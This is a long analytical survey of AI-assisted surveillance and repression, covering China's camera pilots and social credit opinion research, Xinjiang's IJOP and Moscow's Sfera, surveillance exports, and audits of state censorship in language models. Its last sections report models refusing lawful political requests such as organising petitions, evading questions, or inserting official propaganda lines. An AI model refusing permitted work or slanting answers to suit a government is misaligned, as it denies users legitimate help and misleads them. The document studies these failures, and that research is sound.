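Xu describes the number of political prisoners as almost doubling, because the average county had only 0.13 new ones a year. The increase amounts to about 60 additional prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. His data come from a US congressional commission's list of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017, which includes only cases that human rights groups or others managed to record. The result holds without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where arrests are far more common. By 2017 the gap between pilot and other counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that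 citizens may have learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data.

A government may also have installed the system first in places where it was already planning a crackdown, but Xu found that past political arrests didn't predict which counties joined the camera pilots. His second calculation, which allows for the previous year's level of repression, gives the lower figure for security spending in the table. The findings on public services are harder to interpret. Xu counts lower grain and cotton harvests as a sign of reduced support for farmers, but harvests also fall when towns spread over farmland, and expanding towns may be more likely to get cameras.

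The Golden Shield relied mostly on databases and ordinary cameras, so Xu's results are more about digital surveillance than about AI. Xu's finding of more arrests and *AI-tocracy*'s finding of less unrest are still consistent with Dragu and Lupu's model, in which a country with less unrest can be more repressive.

Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers, but counties with the Golden Shield spent more on security, even though the central government paid for most of the system itself. Both findings can be true, because software can take over some patrols and still produce more suspects for prosecutors and courts to deal with. At least in its early years, digital surveillance seems to have lowered the cost of finding each opponent without lowering the total cost of the security apparatus.

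### Public approval of social credit

How much surveillance angers people depends partly on what they already think of it. Much of the research on this concerns China's social credit systems, which reward or punish people and companies for behaviour that officials consider trustworthy or untrustworthy. Someone on a blacklist may be unable to get a loan, a train ticket or a government job. The systems use less AI than their reputation suggests. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from a Stanford University centre, 43 cities had pilot systems by 2018, and most local systems were data-sharing platforms that made limited use of advanced algorithms.

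Surveys have found that many Chinese citizens approve of social credit systems. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) reported a surprisingly high degree of approval, usually quoted as about 80%, with the strongest support among richer, better-educated and urban people. Approval was lower among students surveyed at three Chinese universities, according to *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), a report from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Each of four social credit measures had the approval of between 41% and 57% of the Chinese students, and of no more than 19% of the German students who answered the same questions.

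One explanation is that people approve because they don't know what the systems can do. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested this with 750 students at three universities, whom they randomly divided into four groups. One group read about social credit being used to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use for political repression, such as punishing someone who had criticised the government. A third read both, and the fourth read neither.

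Average support for social credit was 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while reading about public order didn't raise it. The government might therefore prefer people not to think about repression, as SCCEI's summary suggests. Xu and colleagues found that only 2.8% of 646 state media items about social credit had a negative tone, and only one sentence in one article mentioned possible political repression.

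Even if the students had all read about the punishment of a critic, their average support would still have been around 6.6, well above the middle of the scale. Ignorance of such punishment therefore explains some of their approval, but not most of it. People who distrusted strangers supported social credit more, apparently because they hoped it would make others behave better. Someone cheated by a landlord, for example, might accept some political risk in return for better behaviour.

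A later experiment with 1,600 people in China suggests that they object more to the monitoring of their social behaviour than of their finances. In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) found that a critical description of the kind common in Western media lowered support when people also learned that the system monitored their social behaviour, but not when it monitored their finances.

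### Fear, anger and taking part

A ruler cares less about whether people dislike surveillance than about whether they act against it. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities that compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people. Both made the students less willing to take part in civic life, because the students feared that the state would single them out for punishment. But digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in each other and to their view of the regime as legitimate.

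That difference would matter to a government choosing between the two. Informers give people a reason to distrust their friends, whereas cameras don't. If the result holds outside universities, and if people behave as they say they would, a government can frighten them away from politics without doing as much social damage as the Stasi's methods did.

In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), Guo and Kostka studied feelings more closely, with an online experiment on 4,507 people in mainland China and 50 long interviews. Telling participants about the repressive side of eight kinds of digital control made them only slightly more upset, but sharply reduced their positive feelings and their support. Surveillance had a stronger effect than censorship, and both had the most effect when people felt the state was targeting them personally.

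This last result supports the idea behind the calibration dilemma, that a wrongful flag can turn a compliant citizen against the state, but only in part, because people can lose their good feelings about the government without becoming angry enough to resist it. Guo and Kostka note from earlier research that surveillance silences people only when they find the threat of punishment credible, and that it can also provoke anger and evasion.

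The two experiments on awareness produced different results about who reacts most. Xu, Kostka and Cao found that support fell more among students who had heard about social credit only from state media, perhaps because the information was new to them. Guo and Kostka found the strongest reactions among well-educated people between their late twenties and mid-thirties who often read foreign news and had spent time abroad. Both findings may be right, since the experiments covered different people and different practices. But censors have a practical interest in whether the people most likely to turn against surveillance have heard nothing about its repressive side or have already heard a lot, and the two findings support opposite answers.

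### Why people may not answer truthfully

All these surveys ask people about a government that may be watching them. People who fear that their answers could reach the police have good reason to feign approval, which political scientists call preference falsification. Opinion polls, including those about surveillance, are therefore less trustworthy in states that are better at surveillance.

A list experiment tries to measure opinions that people may hide, without asking anyone to reveal their own. Suppose 1,000 people read three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. Their average is 1.8. Another 1,000 people, chosen at random, read the same three statements plus "I trust the central government", and their average is 2.5. The difference of 0.7 must come from the added statement, so about 70% of people trust the government.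 If 95% say they trust it when asked directly, about 25% are hiding distrust.

The method does not hide the answers of people who agree with all four statements or with none, so researchers have to choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. It is also much less precise than a direct question. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the estimate in this example could be off by eight percentage points in either direction, compared with about one point for a direct question to the same 2,000 people. A respondent who thinks the state is recording her every keystroke may not trust the method at all.

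*Making the List* compares several list experiments in China, which have given very different results. In a face-to-face national survey in 2012–2013, distrust of the central government was only 4 percentage points higher with a list than with a direct question. Two later studies that recruited people online found gaps of 25 and 28 points. The online participants may have been less typical of the country, or people interviewed in person may have felt less anonymous even with a list. Fear may also have grown between the surveys. If the larger figures are right, the roughly 80% approval of social credit in direct surveys could be far too high.

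Exaggerated support is less of a problem in experiments that compare randomly chosen groups. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the exaggeration disappears when one group's average is subtracted from another's. But a story about the state punishing a critic might also frighten readers into hiding more of what they think, and then the true drop in support would be larger than the 12% that Xu, Kostka and Cao measured.

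Guo and Kostka found a hint that survey respondents hide their opposition to surveillance. Learning about digital control worsened people's attitudes much more when the questions described hypothetical situations than when they described real ones, perhaps because people felt safer criticising an imaginary government policy. Guo and Kostka also suggest that respondents may not be lying, since someone who has to live under surveillance every day may find it easier to decide that it isn't so bad. The difference matters to the ruler because people who are hiding their anger might show it once they see a crowd doing the same, while people who have talked themselves into accepting surveillance have less anger to show.

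## Case studies of surveillance and policing systems in use

Researchers have to study one system at a time to learn how a phone call or a walk past a camera leads to detention, because averages and surveys can't show this. They use court files, leaked police documents and the accounts of people the police detained.

Sania and colleagues compared six systems, four of them in countries that count as democracies.

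| System | Where | What it does | A problem the comparison identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates | Police log vague reasons for their searches, so audits achieve little |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects among passers-by | Officers decide for themselves what use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
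| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommended people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target, despite a 10% error rate |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data and flags people | Targets Uyghurs as a group |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | The law on biometric data exempts the security agencies |

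They followed each system through ten stages of its life: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, links to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. Along the way they looked for features that promote any of six marks of authoritarianism:

- Coercive capacity: the executive gains more force or other means of compulsion.
- Erosion of accountability: oversight gets weaker or disappears.
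- Symbolic safeguards: checks exist on paper, but nobody enforces them.
- Information control: the state monopolises or manipulates information, including through intrusive monitoring.
- Anticipatory repression: officials intimidate or detain people before they have done anything.
- Boundary control: the state sorts people into categories that deny some of them, particularly minorities, their rights.

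Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ between democracies and autocracies but found no clear pattern by regime. Police in Britain, Moscow and Xinjiang all drew on databases that officials had built for other purposes. The American system had its own problem because no single authority runs it. Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, and informal sharing between them and the police lets federal agencies get around state laws.

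Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable authoritarianism and left the features that limit it for later work, so their study could not have shown that democracies restrain these systems better. Some details of the cases suggest, though, that the regime matters once a fault is found. Outside evaluators tested only the Dutch and British systems, and only Amsterdam formally scrapped its system after audits had found bias. The choice of cases also affects the findings, because journalists and rights groups investigate systems that alarm them, and a camera network that police use only to find stolen cars is unlikely to become a case study.

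### From a phone call to a camp in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs live, and sends officials the names of people to investigate. The most detailed account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use.

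The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, which record where people go, and on data about electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials and informants gather much of the other data. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials on regular visits to people's homes, and the app prompts them for details as small as the colour of a resident's car. Police in Ürümqi, the regional capital, also collect huge amounts of information from community informants, as The Intercept (2021) found in a leaked police database.

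The platform then applies rules, and those in the app are simple. If someone drives a car registered to another person, or uses more electricity than normal, an officer receives an instruction to investigate. The officer must also record whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture includes a woman whom Human Rights Watch (2020) calls Ms. T. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers called the number, Ms. T's sister answered. The police had questioned Ms. T about this sister around the time they detained her. The sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

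Officials evaluated each person the platform flagged before sending anyone to a camp, but they cleared very few people. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, obtained secret bulletins about the platform. One covers a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. According to the Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, formally arrested 706 and put 2,096 under surveillance. Another 5,508 couldn't be reached for the time being. Officials locked up 87% of the people they could reach. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", but experts who examined them for ICIJ judged them authentic.

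If the Aksu list is typical, few of these people can have been dangerous. It gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about one person in ten, and the authorities didn't accuse anyone in this group of planning or committing violence. About four in five of this group were detained because they were related to someone under suspicion.

An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that so many harmless people ended up in camps because each area had an arrest quota. To meet it, the police began picking people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. By this account, officials later grew tired and stopped checking properly. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked him whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

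This bears on the argument that AI could free a ruler from depending on officials. The app scores officials on the tasks they complete and lets their superiors monitor them, and the authorities also detained officials they suspected of disloyalty as part of the wider campaign. The platform was therefore partly a tool for controlling the officials who carried out the repression, but they still found a way to fake the work.

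It is uncertain how much of this relied on AI. Facial recognition helped to identify people on cameras and at checkpoints. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the platform substitutes AI for human judgement. But the rules that Human Rights Watch found in the app did not require AI, and no outsider has examined the central system. Officials, informants and arrest quotas explain a large part of the detentions.

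According to Human Rights Watch (2026), some camps appear to have closed, but mass surveillance continues and hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison. Officials have also used the platform's data for other purposes, such as screening applicants for police jobs and choosing workers to send to factories elsewhere in China. The state-owned company behind the platform has built another for almost $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority.

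### From a protest to a ticket gate in Moscow

Russia's Sfera does less than the IJOP, but AI plays a clearer part in it. The International Press Institute (IPI) describes Sfera as a facial recognition system in every Moscow metro station. Police were detaining protesters at the ticket gates before Face Pay, which lets passengers pay by face, opened in October 2021. This is evidence against Sania and colleagues' description of Sfera as a payment system.

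The Russian rights group OVD-Info has pieced together how the police find protesters from case files, court rulings and the accounts of people they detained. OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) describes roughly these steps:

1. City cameras film a rally, and Moscow's Department of Information Technologies stores the footage.
2. Software compares faces in the footage with photographs that the state already holds, mostly from passports, and gives each match a similarity score.
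3. The police visit the person's home, or cameras in the metro and at the entrances to blocks of flats help to find them.
4. Officers take the person to a police station and write a report, and a court imposes a fine, community service or a short jail term.

A camera filmed the activist Dmitry Ivanov in a medical mask at a rally in January 2021, and his facial recognition score was 77.87%. No Russian rule sets a minimum score for police to act on. Ten days after the rally, police detained Vladimir Zalishchak, a local councillor, at Krylatskoye station. Officers wrote in their report that a facial recognition system on the ticket gate had identified him.

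The police used these methods heavily after a rally on 21 April 2021 in support of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They made few arrests in Moscow that day but detained more than 100 people there over the following week. Courts received more than 180 cases. By the official count, about 6,000 people had attended, so around 3% faced a case within a week. Each protester's risk was low, but nobody at the rally could tell who would face one.

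Some of those detained may not have been at the rally. Of 164 people who contacted OVD-Info afterwards, 33 left the police station without a report against them. The police couldn't match some of them to the pictures, and one man's lawyer proved that his client had been elsewhere. But 33 in 164 is not the software's error rate, because others among the 33 avoided a report due to technical problems, and people who seek help from a rights group aren't a random sample.

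Reuters journalists reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow cases for *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. People appealed 153 guilty outcomes, and the courts left about 90% of them in place.

In 2022 the police began to stop people before they could protest. Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee. In May 2022 he stood alone in Pushkin Square with a poster calling for peace in Ukraine. Just over a week later, officers stopped him in the metro on his way to an anti-war protest because the cameras had flagged him for his activism. They released him after a few hours and detained him again the same day.

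Many of Russia's preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022 fell on national holidays. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* reports 37 on Victory Day, 43 on Russia Day and 41 on Flag Day. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reports at least 595 known cases of facial recognition being used against dissenters across all years, 141 of them preventive.

The word "predictive" overstates what this system did, since a list of past offenders and a calendar of holidays would produce much the same forecast. In some cases, the police admitted that they had listed people because of earlier prosecutions for protesting or for "discrediting" the army. AI was used to pick a few hundred faces out of the crowds passing through the metro, which people can't do. The officers who made the arrests didn't always know the reason for them. When they stopped the journalist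 Pyotr Ivanov on Russia Day, they could tell him only that the system had flagged him, IPI reports.

Russian officials rarely admit in writing that they used facial recognition, so much of the evidence is indirect. The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in the leading judgment, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political prisoner. Police from the anti-extremism centre found a video of it on the messaging app Telegram, identified him and detained him in a metro carriage. Neither the case file nor the Russian government mentioned facial recognition, but the court treated its use as proven and ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. The judges relied partly on OVD-Info's research, so their ruling doesn't independently confirm that research.

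The judgment changed little in Moscow, because Russia refuses to comply with the court. By the end of 2022, OVD-Info had helped people file 18 lawsuits in Russia against preventive detentions that used Sfera. As of August 2023, no court of first instance had ruled for the detainee in any case OVD-Info knew of.

### Graffiti, headscarves and old protest footage

More recent cases involve smaller acts and sometimes harsher penalties. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (October 2026) describes a 15-year-old girl in the Stavropol region of Russia who wrote "Navalny" on a bus stop in February 2026. A court sentenced her in June to 70 hours of compulsory labour. Yuri, a pensioner in Astrakhan, received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings in red marker.

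Police identified both of them from surveillance footage, but may have done so without facial recognition software. Officers from the anti-extremism centre were already monitoring the district around the girl's bus stop, and a local officer who watches a recording may know the person in it. As of May 2026, only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras were connected to AI, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. That is still about a million cameras, and Moscow has far more than its share of them. According to *Surveillance of the population*, an overview by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), about 50,000 cameras in St Petersburg reportedly have software meant to recognise ethnicity, which the city wants for monitoring gatherings of immigrants.

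The Insider reports that Iran uses cameras to find women with uncovered heads in cars, shops and streets, and software to match their faces to the national passport database. The system then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses without direct police involvement. If this is accurate, it is one of the few cases in which AI both identifies the person and starts the punishment. The state would not need an officer willing to confront a woman in the street, at least until she refused to pay. It is harder to judge how much facial recognition contributes when women are in cars, since a number plate is enough to trace the owner.

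In Belarus, the security services have used AI to search footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests, and people have gone to prison years after taking part. The Insider reports that police in Turkey detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, and attributes the detentions to software that compared street footage with social media profiles. This probably overstates the software's role, because police at a large protest also arrest people on the spot.

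### What the police could do without AI

Nobody can observe what would have happened in Moscow or Xinjiang in the same years without these surveillance and policing systems, so a single case offers only clues about their effect on protest. Comparisons over time and across places can narrow down that effect, as Beraja and colleagues tried to do.

In Russia, the best clue to what facial recognition adds to policing is the change in who was detained after protests. In 2018 OVD-Info counted 219 detentions after protests had ended, usually of one or two people per event. Those detained days or weeks later were generally public figures, journalists or prominent activists whom officers knew by sight. In 2021 it counted at least 454 such detentions, 363 of them after the April rally, and those detained included students, a professor and a gastroenterologist. One would expect facial recognition to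 help police identify people they don't already know. However, OVD-Info also credits social media monitoring, and the government was cracking down harder on Navalny's supporters that year, so the number would probably have risen anyway.

The case that AI caused the detentions in Xinjiang is weaker. The crackdown escalated after Chen Quanguo became the region's party chief in August 2016 and introduced a dense network of street-corner police stations, as he had in Tibet, his previous post. If his officials had quotas to fill, they would have detained a great many people even without the AI platform, though perhaps different ones.

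A comparison with China under Mao suggests that AI and databases made mass control, which was already possible, compatible with a market economy. Human Rights Watch notes that under Mao the police could detain anyone who left the place where they were registered to live, and the state enforced this without computers. Such a rule would cripple a modern economy that needs workers to move around. The IJOP and its checkpoints allow a graded version, in which some people travel freely, others can't leave their town and others go to a camp.

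The Chinese government says Xinjiang had no terrorist attacks in the three years to 2019, and argues that this shows the measures worked. The claim is hard to verify because the authorities control what anyone can report about violence in the region. Even if it is true, the lack of attacks can't be credited to the software, because the authorities had also locked up as many as a million people.

### Pursuing people abroad

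Exile used to offer some safety from this kind of policing. In spring 2023 it became known that Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians had fled to avoid the draft, had joined Russia's facial recognition system. OVD-Info expects that anyone on Russia's wanted list can now be traced there too.

The documented methods used against most exiles, though, are older. China's secret bulletins contain orders to track Uyghurs overseas, and they implicate Chinese embassies and consulates in the work. Some Uyghurs who visited Xinjiang from abroad say officials pressed them for information about activists, a long-standing way for secret police to recruit informers. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence have sent exiled opposition figures phishing emails to steal their passwords, which doesn't require AI.

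*How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) gives one clear example of AI used in transnational repression. In 2025, actors linked to the Chinese state circulated a deepfake, a realistic fabricated video, to discredit Rushan Abbas, who runs a Uyghur advocacy group in the United States. Harrison and Wisniak also warn that AI agents could watch exile communities around the clock and identify anonymous critics, but they don't name a government that has used agents this way. They point out that victims take risks by coming forward and that governments hide their systems, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that governments aren't doing this.

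### Who sells to whom

Few of these governments built their systems alone. The table lists some of the sales and transfers that journalists and researchers have documented.

| Supplier | Customer | What changed hands | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | Russia | Up to 80% of the cameras in use in 2024, sold under Russian brands | Global Voices |
| Chinese companies | Iran | Facial recognition and internet filtering equipment | Global Voices |
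| Chinese companies | Gulf states and Turkey | "Smart city" projects, including 11 in the United Arab Emirates, 7 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in Turkey | Global Voices |
| NtechLab (Russia) | Iran | FindFace, a facial recognition system | Global Voices |
| Russia | Ariantel, an Iranian mobile operator | Technology for intercepting calls and internet traffic | The Insider |

Authoritarian governments also get surveillance technology from companies in democracies. An investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that American companies had brought predictive policing to China and that American technology had enabled the mass detentions in Xinjiang. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents from 2024 and 2025 about data centres in Xinjiang.

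Supplying parts for these systems gives other countries only limited leverage. According to Biometric Update, NtechLab and VisionLabs, two of the companies that supplied algorithms for Moscow's cameras, built their products to run on chips from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia stopped selling to Russian companies in March 2022. The wave of preventive detentions in the metro still came in the months that followed, because an export ban doesn't disable equipment already in place.

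Democratic governments also buy surveillance technology. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (October 2026) applies the word "authoritarian" to ways of using technology instead of to regimes, much as Sania and colleagues do. Its examples of facial recognition come from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom. Its cases of spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone, include Poland, Greece, Mexico and the US immigration enforcement agency, as well as Egypt and the Gulf monarchies. Spyware and the tools that copy a phone's contents can work without AI, so the report is better evidence for the spread of authoritarian practices than for AI's role in them.

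### Language models in security agencies

A security agency that has intercepted millions of messages could use a large language model to sort them. There is much less evidence for this use than for facial recognition, and a good deal of the evidence about language models comes from people with a reason to exaggerate.

Vendors may exaggerate what their systems do to win sales, and officials may do so to look modern. In October 2023 the head of NtechLab announced that its system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, according to VSquare, an investigative outlet. Since so few of the country's cameras had AI even in 2026, "working in a region" may mean a handful of streets. In July 2026 Alexander Bastrykin, who heads Russia's Investigative Committee, said that AI was helping his investigators find extremists in large volumes of data and had identified hundreds of suspects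 on video. Such announcements don't show how many suspects were correctly identified, or how many the investigators would have found without AI.

Some uses are plausible because they need only ordinary commercial technology. The Insider reports that software now transcribes phone calls recorded by Russia's interception system so that the security services can search and analyse the text. It also reports that Chinese internet companies have trained models to detect sarcasm and read distorted images, and no longer need large numbers of human censors. Egypt reportedly had a system that scanned social media and messaging apps for 26 categories of content, from insults to religion to calls for protest. Such sorting does not require a large language model, though a modern one should do it better.

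The firmest evidence comes from an AI company's own records. In February 2026 OpenAI blocked a user in China who had tried to use ChatGPT for a campaign against critics of China, including Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user had asked for templates for hostile comments and help with sending fake complaints to Japanese politicians. The investigation exposed a secret network with hundreds of employees and thousands of bots, so the operation needed a large staff even with AI. The same network used Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. An agency that runs such a model on its own computers leaves no records with an outside company, so public evidence will tend to miss the most careful users.

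The best-documented attempt by a security service to build such a tool for itself failed. Russia's FSB, the main successor to the KGB, hired a company in Kazan to develop a system called Pauk ("spider"). An AI agent was supposed to read Russian and foreign media, combine what it found with the FSB's secret files, identify opposition figures and forecast protests. The developers couldn't get the language models to work reliably across the public and secret networks, and the project stopped. FSB duty officers still monitor the media with their old collection tools and write the daily summaries for their superiors.

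## Tests of censorship and propaganda by AI models

The FSB could not get language models to work reliably for its own officers, but a government can influence the models that citizens use without building one. Developers train models on text that comes largely from the web, so a state changes what a model learns when it fills the web with its own articles and deletes its critics' posts. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, which can include refusals or the official position on Taiwan. Once the model is running as a service, separate software can block particular questions and answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) records that in early 2025 DeepSeek's service answered some sensitive questions with only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". A government can also pass laws that make companies do all of this.

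Censorship in a model's weights reaches everyone who downloads them, while a filter affects only the users of one service.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. It must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration.

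Staff at China's regulator have audited models, looking mainly at how they answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had become better at blocking sensitive content. The regulator therefore influences training data and filters as well as finished models. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* reports that the rules also require identity verification and human review of politically sensitive functions. Global Voices points out that China's AI rules give users some protection from companies but don't restrict the state.

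A company that must decide for itself what to block has a reason to block too much. The regulator can fine it or shut it down if its model produces forbidden content, while an unnecessary refusal usually only annoys a user.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 2023 and 2025, in most cases 100 times each. They chose topics that censors had removed from social media, that Human Rights Watch had covered, or that had Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models checked for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of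 the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so lower capability or greater caution in the Chinese models doesn't explain it alone. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model whose tested version predated the Interim Measures. That fits with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown causation.

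In a more precise test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in different countries, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in an invented place |
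|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities instead, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising other people (60%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33%). They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

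The models are less selective than those censors, though. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, even though they could recognise such requests. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify them, the three Chinese models that always agreed to do so correctly labelled 95% as not mobilising anyone. Cautious developers may have made the models refuse too broadly, but general safety training or the training data could have had the same effect. The American models also refused more when the request was about China, so this kind of gap doesn't prove that a Chinese regulator caused it.

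### Why refusal rates vary so much between audits

Audits differ on how much the language of the question matters, partly because they measure different things. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but the difference was small compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, measured how often answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the figure was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

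Liu and colleagues found that in Chinese, the models often avoided a request without openly refusing it, for example by giving heavily qualified help or sending the user to official channels. Such answers made up 23% of political responses in Chinese and 2% in English, so an audit that counts only open refusals will miss a good deal of censorship in Chinese.

A model can also answer a question and add the government's official line. When Estonian analysts asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, it referred vaguely to international concerns and added, unprompted, that China had consistently supported peace, according to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that Chinese models that interpret images have moved from refusing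 to reframing.

The choice of questions affects refusal rates even more than the language does. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's refusal rate across a wide range of social topics was under 3% in both languages. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions, mainly when the accompanying documents named Chinese leaders. A chatbot can therefore refuse 86% of questions about political organising in China and still almost never refuse an ordinary user.

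There is less evidence about other authoritarian countries. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions asked in Russian about political figures. Global Voices reports that in June 2026 an executive at Sberbank, the Russian bank that develops GigaChat, said the bank was offering countries in the Global South Russian models adapted to "local values". The models are hard to sell because they lag behind American and Chinese ones.

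### Whether the censorship survives a download

Since anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, researchers can test it without the company's filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored, leaving out any that three models from other developers treated as harmful. They found that the censorship persisted in privately run copies. Fewer than 3% of the censored answers were open refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to it since ancient times, and R1 gave them without its usual written reasoning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified internal features in R1 and Qwen3 that correspond to alignment with the Chinese government, which also suggests that some of the censorship is in the models' weights.

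But a copy of R1 may behave differently depending on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. The host's settings may explain the difference. R1's censored answers come without reasoning, so a host that made it reason before every answer might avoid many of them.

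Developers can also censor a model through a filter on their own service, outside the model's weights. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China on its own service. That filter would not apply to someone who runs the model elsewhere.

Outside groups have also retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, and the altered versions refuse less while still reasoning well, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The effect of distillation, in which developers train a new model on an existing model's answers, is less clear. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that censorship carried over to models distilled from R1. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT distilled DeepSeek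 V4 Flash into a model that did not inherit its censorship. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so the training answers may have contained little about Chinese politics. The company tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models.

### American models and other countries' speech laws

Models built in democracies can also reproduce an authoritarian government's restrictions. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American, in March 2026. It asked in English, from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer places.

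Models differed greatly in what they refused to produce, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material.

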